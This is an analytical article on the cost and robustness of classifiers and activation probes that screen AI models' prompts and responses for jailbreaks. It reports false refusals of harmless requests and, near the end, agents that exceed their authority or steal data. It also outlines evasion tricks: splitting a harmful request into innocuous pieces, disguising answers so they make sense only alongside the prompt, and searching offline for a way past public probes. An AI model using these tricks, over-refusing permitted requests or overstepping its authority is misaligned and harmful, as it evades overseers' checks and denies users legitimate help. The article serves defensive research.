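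The scores on Qwen's answers are higher, but some of them are based on very few harmful answers. On one test set, an F1 of 83.1 and an accuracy of 98.9% are consistent with a sample of 94 answers in which the detector caught the only harmful answer and flagged one harmless answer by mistake. A classifier that called every answer in that sample harmless would have been just as accurate.

The detector also did worse on unfamiliar data. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one test set and tested it on the other four, its average F1 was 41.9 to 59.3 for Llama and 58.7 to 72.2 for Qwen. After only one token, the detector may be relying mostly on the prompt. A matched-pair test like the one Lenin and colleagues used would help show whether it is.

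If the detector blocks an answer, the service has wasted only the main model's prefill and one token. The detector can still miss harm that develops later, because the first token is a poor predictor of what a long answer will contain several paragraphs in.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a check that runs throughout the answer. At a randomly selected 20% of decoding steps, a fine-tuned copy of the main model reads the answer so far, followed by the words "Note that this is". The check measures how likely the copy is to continue with "illegal and unethical". If that phrase is likely enough, the service stops the answer and returns a refusal.

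Zhao and colleagues tested their defence on 520 jailbreak prompts from each of seven attack methods. It raised the share of attacks that failed from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral 7B. The best of the other defences reached 85.5% on Qwen and 93.6% on Mistral. The signal was strongest immediately after the harmful text appeared and much weaker later, so checking during generation worked better than checking once at the end.

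Collecting this evidence takes a lot of computation, because the copy is as large as the main model. For a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the copy would have to read all 1,000 tokens and process the added phrase about 100 times. If the phrase is eight tokens long, that takes about 1.8 times the main model's own computation, even with a cache. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) instead uses linear probes on activations that the main model has already computed, which makes scoring every token practical.

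## Can responses be monitored at almost no extra cost?

Anthropic's first system for monitoring responses, Constitutional Classifiers, was expensive. Introduced in January 2025, it used two separate language models as classifiers, one to read the prompt and another to score the response as the main model wrote it. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what the main model may help with. The constitution allows college chemistry homework, for example, but not the synthesis of chemical weapons.

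According to Anthropic, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised compute costs by 23.7% and made the main model refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless requests. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would be 3,800 extra refusals a day.

### Reusing the main model's work on the prompt

A separate guard processes text that the main model has to process anyway. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether a classifier could use the main model's activations instead. They studied only prompt classifiers because prompts make up most of the tokens a service processes, and because a prompt classifier can share computation with the main model, which processes the same text.

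The simplest method was a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues tried three versions:

- The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt and scores the average.
- The moving-average probe scores each token and keeps a running average in which the newest score counts for half. Its verdict is the highest value the average reaches.
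- The suffix probe adds a question after the prompt, asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the activations at the end of that question.

The difference matters most for long prompts. If ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the plain average is only 0.06, but the moving average reaches 0.90.

The other method was to copy the main model's last layer and train the copy to write "harmful" or "not". The main model keeps its own last layer, so its answers don't change.

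The team trained these classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for information about biological weapons. It then compared them with separate guards of several sizes, measuring how many harmful prompts each caught at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

| Classifier | Cost as a share of the main model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than a separate guard costing 0.6% |
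| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between separate guards costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate guard costing 25% |

The costs of the four methods are illustrative, because the true figures depend on details of the main model that Anthropic keeps confidential. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement.

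Nobody in this study tried to fool the new classifiers. About 2,500 of the harmful test prompts came from people attacking a different guard on a different main model, and the team generated the other roughly 4,000 by transforming a fixed set of dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model the attacker is manipulating.

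### Reading the prompt and response together

Anthropic returned to monitoring responses in January 2026 with *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further testing had found two weaknesses in the original pair of classifiers. Attackers could get a harmful request past the prompt classifier by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces for the main model to reassemble. They could also have the main model disguise its answer in wording that made sense only alongside the prompt, which the response classifier was not given.

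These tricks also make the main model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The lost accuracy gives some protection, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It classifies the prompt alone, then the response in batches of tokens as the main model generates them, with the cached prompt as context. Anthropic reused its prompt classifier, fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, without training it specifically for the new task. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more than the pair, which had used a smaller model to check responses.

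To compare the two systems, Anthropic offered bounties to outside testers (red-teamers) who could find a single method for getting answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the pair and two in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier.

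The rate per query fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust, two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would still come from the smaller test about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the pair of separate classifiers and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Anthropic argues that this difference matters little, since earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The exchange classifier has evidence that each of the separate classifiers lacked, which is a better reason to expect an improvement than these counts.

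### What a cascade costs

A cascade avoids running the expensive classifier on everything. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second stage costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a share e of exchanges, the average cost is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

Anthropic's first cascade used two exchange classifiers. The first was an internal model about a third the size and cost of the second, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is 1, the cascade costs 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, and the first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of that.

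According to the formula, halving the cost of the first stage would reduce the total cost by 38%, while halving the escalated share would reduce it by only 12%.

This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from the newer second-stage classifier and its more efficient software, which would have cut compute threefold even without a first stage. The two-stage design accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, compared with the 2.3 that the formula gives from the rounded figures.

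Replacing the first stage with a probe makes c₁ almost zero. The probe in Anthropic's final system escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the cost falls from 0.433 to about 0.055. This 7.9-fold reduction matches the eightfold saving Anthropic reports over its first cascade. Together, the changes cut the cost of the original exchange classifier by a factor of about 40.

The earlier study by Cunningham and colleagues used the same formula with a second stage as large as the main model. If a service limits the whole cascade to 5% of the main model's compute, then under the illustrative compute figures above it can escalate 4.9% of prompts with the moving-average probe as the first stage, but only 0.75% with the retrained layer. This explains why the probe was the best first stage when compute was tightly limited, although the retrained layer was the better classifier.

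As with a gate that escalates, false alarms in the first stage do little damage, but the second stage can't catch attacks that the first stage misses. If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 90%. An attacker who can reliably fool the weaker classifier never reaches the stronger one. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier tests.

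### Training a probe to score every token

The new probe reads activations from all layers of the main model after each token. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, *Constitutional Classifiers++* calculates that scoring takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. Even the 0.8-billion-parameter guard in the earlier examples needs over 4,000 times as many as the probe.

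Suppose two exchanges start with the same words and only one turns harmful. With one label per exchange, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Both Qwen Team and Lenin and colleagues solved this problem by finding where the harm begins.

Anthropic's method doesn't need to know where the harm starts. It begins by averaging the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so if one token's score jumps by 8 and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 0.5. The training loss then gives most weight to the positions with the highest averages:

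L = Σ wₜ · CE(y, pₜ), where wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

Here zₜ is the averaged score at token t, pₜ is the corresponding probability of harm, y is the label of the whole exchange, and CE is the cross-entropy from the earlier formula. The denominator sums over all positions s, so the weights add up to 1. The full formula also divides the scores by a setting that controls how sharply the weight concentrates, which Anthropic set to 1.

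If three positions have scores of −4, −4 and 4, the probe gives each of the first two a 1.8% probability of harm and the last 98.2%. The last position gets 99.9% of the weight.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with Anthropic's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.7 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.4 | 4.0 |

Training with equal weights would penalise the probe for correctly treating the opening of the harmful exchange as safe. Anthropic's weights almost remove that penalty, and they nearly triple the penalty for one confident false alarm in the harmless exchange. These weights suit a monitor because a single flag stops the rest of the answer.

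During use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a moving average, so the service has to store only one number per conversation. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and they worked best together. Smoothing over many more than 16 tokens made the probe less accurate.

On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe missed fewer attacks than the smaller external classifier and almost as few as the Haiku classifier. Anthropic had set all three to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers. The attack figures may also overstate performance, because a flag anywhere in the response counted as a successful defence, even if the model had already output harmful text.

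Averaging the raw scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two external classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier made less similar mistakes than the two external classifiers did, which is plausible because the probe reads the activations of the model under attack, while the Haiku classifier reads only the text.

### How good is the final system?

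The final system runs the probe on every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier also scores the exchange, and the final score is 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The table compares the four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

| System | Model it protected | Compute (original pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
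|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and agrees with the cascade formula. If the original pair added 23.7% to the main model's compute, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. If the main model used a fifth as much compute, the overhead would rise to about 5%, because the second-stage classifier would still use the same amount.

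Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate over a month in a shadow deployment, in which the system classified real traffic without acting on the results. At these rates, a million exchanges would lead to 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so users would still get answers in more than 99% of escalated exchanges.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But its newer version of the separate classifiers already refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the exchange classifier, the cascade and the probe were added. The final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it, although the systems handled traffic for different models at different times.

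The final system had the lowest vulnerability rate, with one found in 198,000 queries, but one discovery is too few to rank it above the first cascade. If the two were equally robust, the final system would have had at most one of their combined six vulnerabilities about half the time. Anthropic also changed the test along the way by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the maximum bounty to $35,000 and giving testers sample questions with grading criteria. The results do support the conclusion that the system came to need far less compute without becoming noticeably easier to break.

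No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions. No one in the bounty programme found such a method against the first cascade either, but expert attackers outside the programme later broke that cascade with substantial effort and automated tools. All of these tests cover only weapons of mass destruction, and Anthropic ran and graded them itself.

### The same approach for a wider range of harms

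*PGuard*, from Alibaba, applies the same idea to open-weight models and covers 29 categories of harm, including fraud, abuse, privacy violations and bad medical advice. It reads activations from three layers of the main model, without changing its parameters, and weights the layers differently at each token. It checks the prompt during prefill, before the response starts, and scores the response during decode.

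The simplest version evaluates each token position separately. The other two also keep a running summary of earlier tokens. One uses moving averages, and the other uses a small recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size state after each token.

Each category has separate thresholds for prompts and responses. With a 122-billion-parameter main model, the moving-average version flags a prompt for dangerous weapons at a probability of 46% and a response at 77%. For theft and fraud, the thresholds are 48% for prompts and 29% for responses. The team chose these thresholds on validation data, so they also reflect how the guard scores each kind of text.

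The developers timed PGuard on the 122-billion-parameter model with eight simultaneous requests, prompts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and 512-token responses. The main model produced 0.82% to 2.26% fewer tokens per second with the guard running. The simplest version of the guard slowed the model least, and the moving-average version slowed it most.

This loss is much larger than a probe's arithmetic alone would cause. PGuard does more than a linear probe, but much of the loss comes from how the guard runs on the hardware. Its many small operations add kernel-launch overhead, and the main model can stall waiting for the guard's results. In one test on the same main model, the moving-average version reduced output by 4.55% before the developers optimised it and 1.53% afterwards. One change was to calculate a score only every ten tokens, while still updating the running summary at every token. At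 40 tokens a second, the next score comes at most about a quarter of a second after any token.

These tests used fairly light loads. On fully loaded hardware, the recurrent version added 3.6% to the cost of serving text, while a large separate guard added up to 170%.

PGuard detects harm about as well as separate guards do. The table compares its moving-average version on Qwen3-8B with Qwen Team's guards, which are built on the same model. OR-Bench consists of harmless requests that sound harmful.

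| Guard | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses | OR-Bench responses flagged | WildChat responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard | 82.7 | 85.8 | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen Team's streaming guard | 83.4 | 83.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen Team's generative guard | 81.4 | 86.6 | 1.4% | 3.9% |

PGuard has an F1 on responses close to the generative guard's but raises far more false alarms on responses to OR-Bench prompts. On WildChat, it flags 44 times the share that Anthropic's classifiers were set to flag. Most of that difference probably comes from differences between their policies, since people ask chatbots for abusive text or medical advice far more often than for nerve agents. Some of the flagged WildChat responses may also break PGuard's policy, even though its developers count them as harmless.

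A broad policy therefore increases the compute a cascade needs. The developers report that using PGuard as a first stage avoids about 99.8% of calls to a second guard, because it flagged only 0.215% of responses on Alpaca, a collection of mostly plain instructions. If it flagged 4.4% of responses, as it did on WildChat with a different main model, it would still avoid about 96% of calls, but the second guard would process about 20 times as many responses.

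The developers also tested this cascade on jailbreaks. Adding the second guard raised average F1 from 95.2 to 96.7 and left recall unchanged. Recall could not have risen, because the second guard checks only what the first has flagged. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 62 harmful items in which the second guard removed two of three false alarms. A test that small is weak evidence of how much a second stage helps.

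Of the harmful responses that PGuard catches, it flags 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens. Some of these early flags may come from the prompt, so the figure may overstate how quickly PGuard detects harm in the response itself. The recurrent version starts processing each response with a summary of the prompt. Testing PGuard on matched pairs like those of Lenin and colleagues would show how much it relies on the prompt, but the developers don't report such a test.

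### What a service needs to reuse activations

A service can read activations only if it runs the main model or the model's provider gives it access. A company that uses another company's model through an API receives only text, so it has to run a separate guard or rely on the provider's. Open-weight models give access to activations, but the serving software must also pass them to the guard without delaying the main model. PGuard works with SGLang, a serving program, and its developers are still adapting it to another, vLLM.

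The savings also depend on using the main model's own computation, without an extra pass like Hidden State Guard's.

Each new main model needs its own trained classifier, because the new model's activations differ from the old one's. *PGuard* requires developers to choose the layers again and then retrain the guard, even when the new model belongs to the same family. A separate guard that reads text can stay in place when the main model changes.

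Training a linear probe takes little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used only about a quarter of its training data for the probe, because more examples didn't help, and could train several probes at once on the same activations. Testing takes more work. A probe that resisted 1,700 hours of attacks on one main model may not resist them on the next, so a developer that replaces its main model every few months has to keep repeating the tests.

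It is also unclear whether probes are harder to fool than separate guards. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Red-teaming of the final system is consistent with this, but the attackers faced a probe and a classifier together and had no access to the model's parameters. If the model's weights and the probe were both public, an attacker could search offline for a way past both, as with any published guard. PGuard's developers tested it only on fixed sets of prompts, and they suggest that role-play and fictional framing might leave too little trace in the activations for it to detect.

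### What developers run in 2026

Several large developers now use activations to monitor their models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes as classifiers that detect misuse with little compute. According to *PGuard*, Google DeepMind's probes escalate less than 10% of traffic, similar to Anthropic's 5.5%.

OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6. In the model's system card, OpenAI says they focus on sensitive domains and can stop an unsafe answer during generation. NeuralTrust, a security company, writes in its summary of the card that the service pauses the stream when the activations look suspicious, while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or resume it. Most users would therefore not have to wait for the slower check. The card also describes an option to retry a prompt on a less capable model, to make the safeguards less disruptive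 for harmless users.

The same summary describes a second monitor that covers every conversation. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a model trained to reason about safety. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a harmful exchange. A topic is probably harder to hide than an intention, but a classifier that escalates every biology question sends many ordinary homework questions to the second stage.

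According to NeuralTrust, Anthropic still uses a cascade in which a probe screens activations across all traffic to Claude Opus 5 and a second stage judges what the probe flags. The policy on what to block can change without changing the cascade. Anthropic says Opus 5's safeguards match those of Claude Fable 5, except that they now allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. They still block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often.

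Anthropic also sells a single model with different levels of protection. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

Both companies use other defences besides real-time classifiers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the model's own refusals, classifiers around the model and later detection of misuse as layers of the same defence. In a risk report, Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty alongside its classifiers. Offline monitoring can't stop an answer, but it can look for patterns across many conversations and doesn't have to finish before the model generates the next token.

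Some monitoring still takes a lot of compute, even when its first stage takes little. OpenAI also monitors its own training runs and internal use for unauthorised actions, such as an agent stealing data. It describes activation classifiers that run at every token and escalate to automated investigators, which use far more compute to examine the agent's reasoning and full sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors surfacing concerning activity, which is far too slow to hold back a chat response.

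OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company now monitors all customer use of Astra that involves tools, with a system that parallels its internal one, and that this has a "significant compute cost". These monitors check whether the model is exceeding its authority, which is a different task from detecting harmful instructions in a response. It can require reading hours of actions, and a low probe score at each token wouldn't show that the whole sequence was safe.
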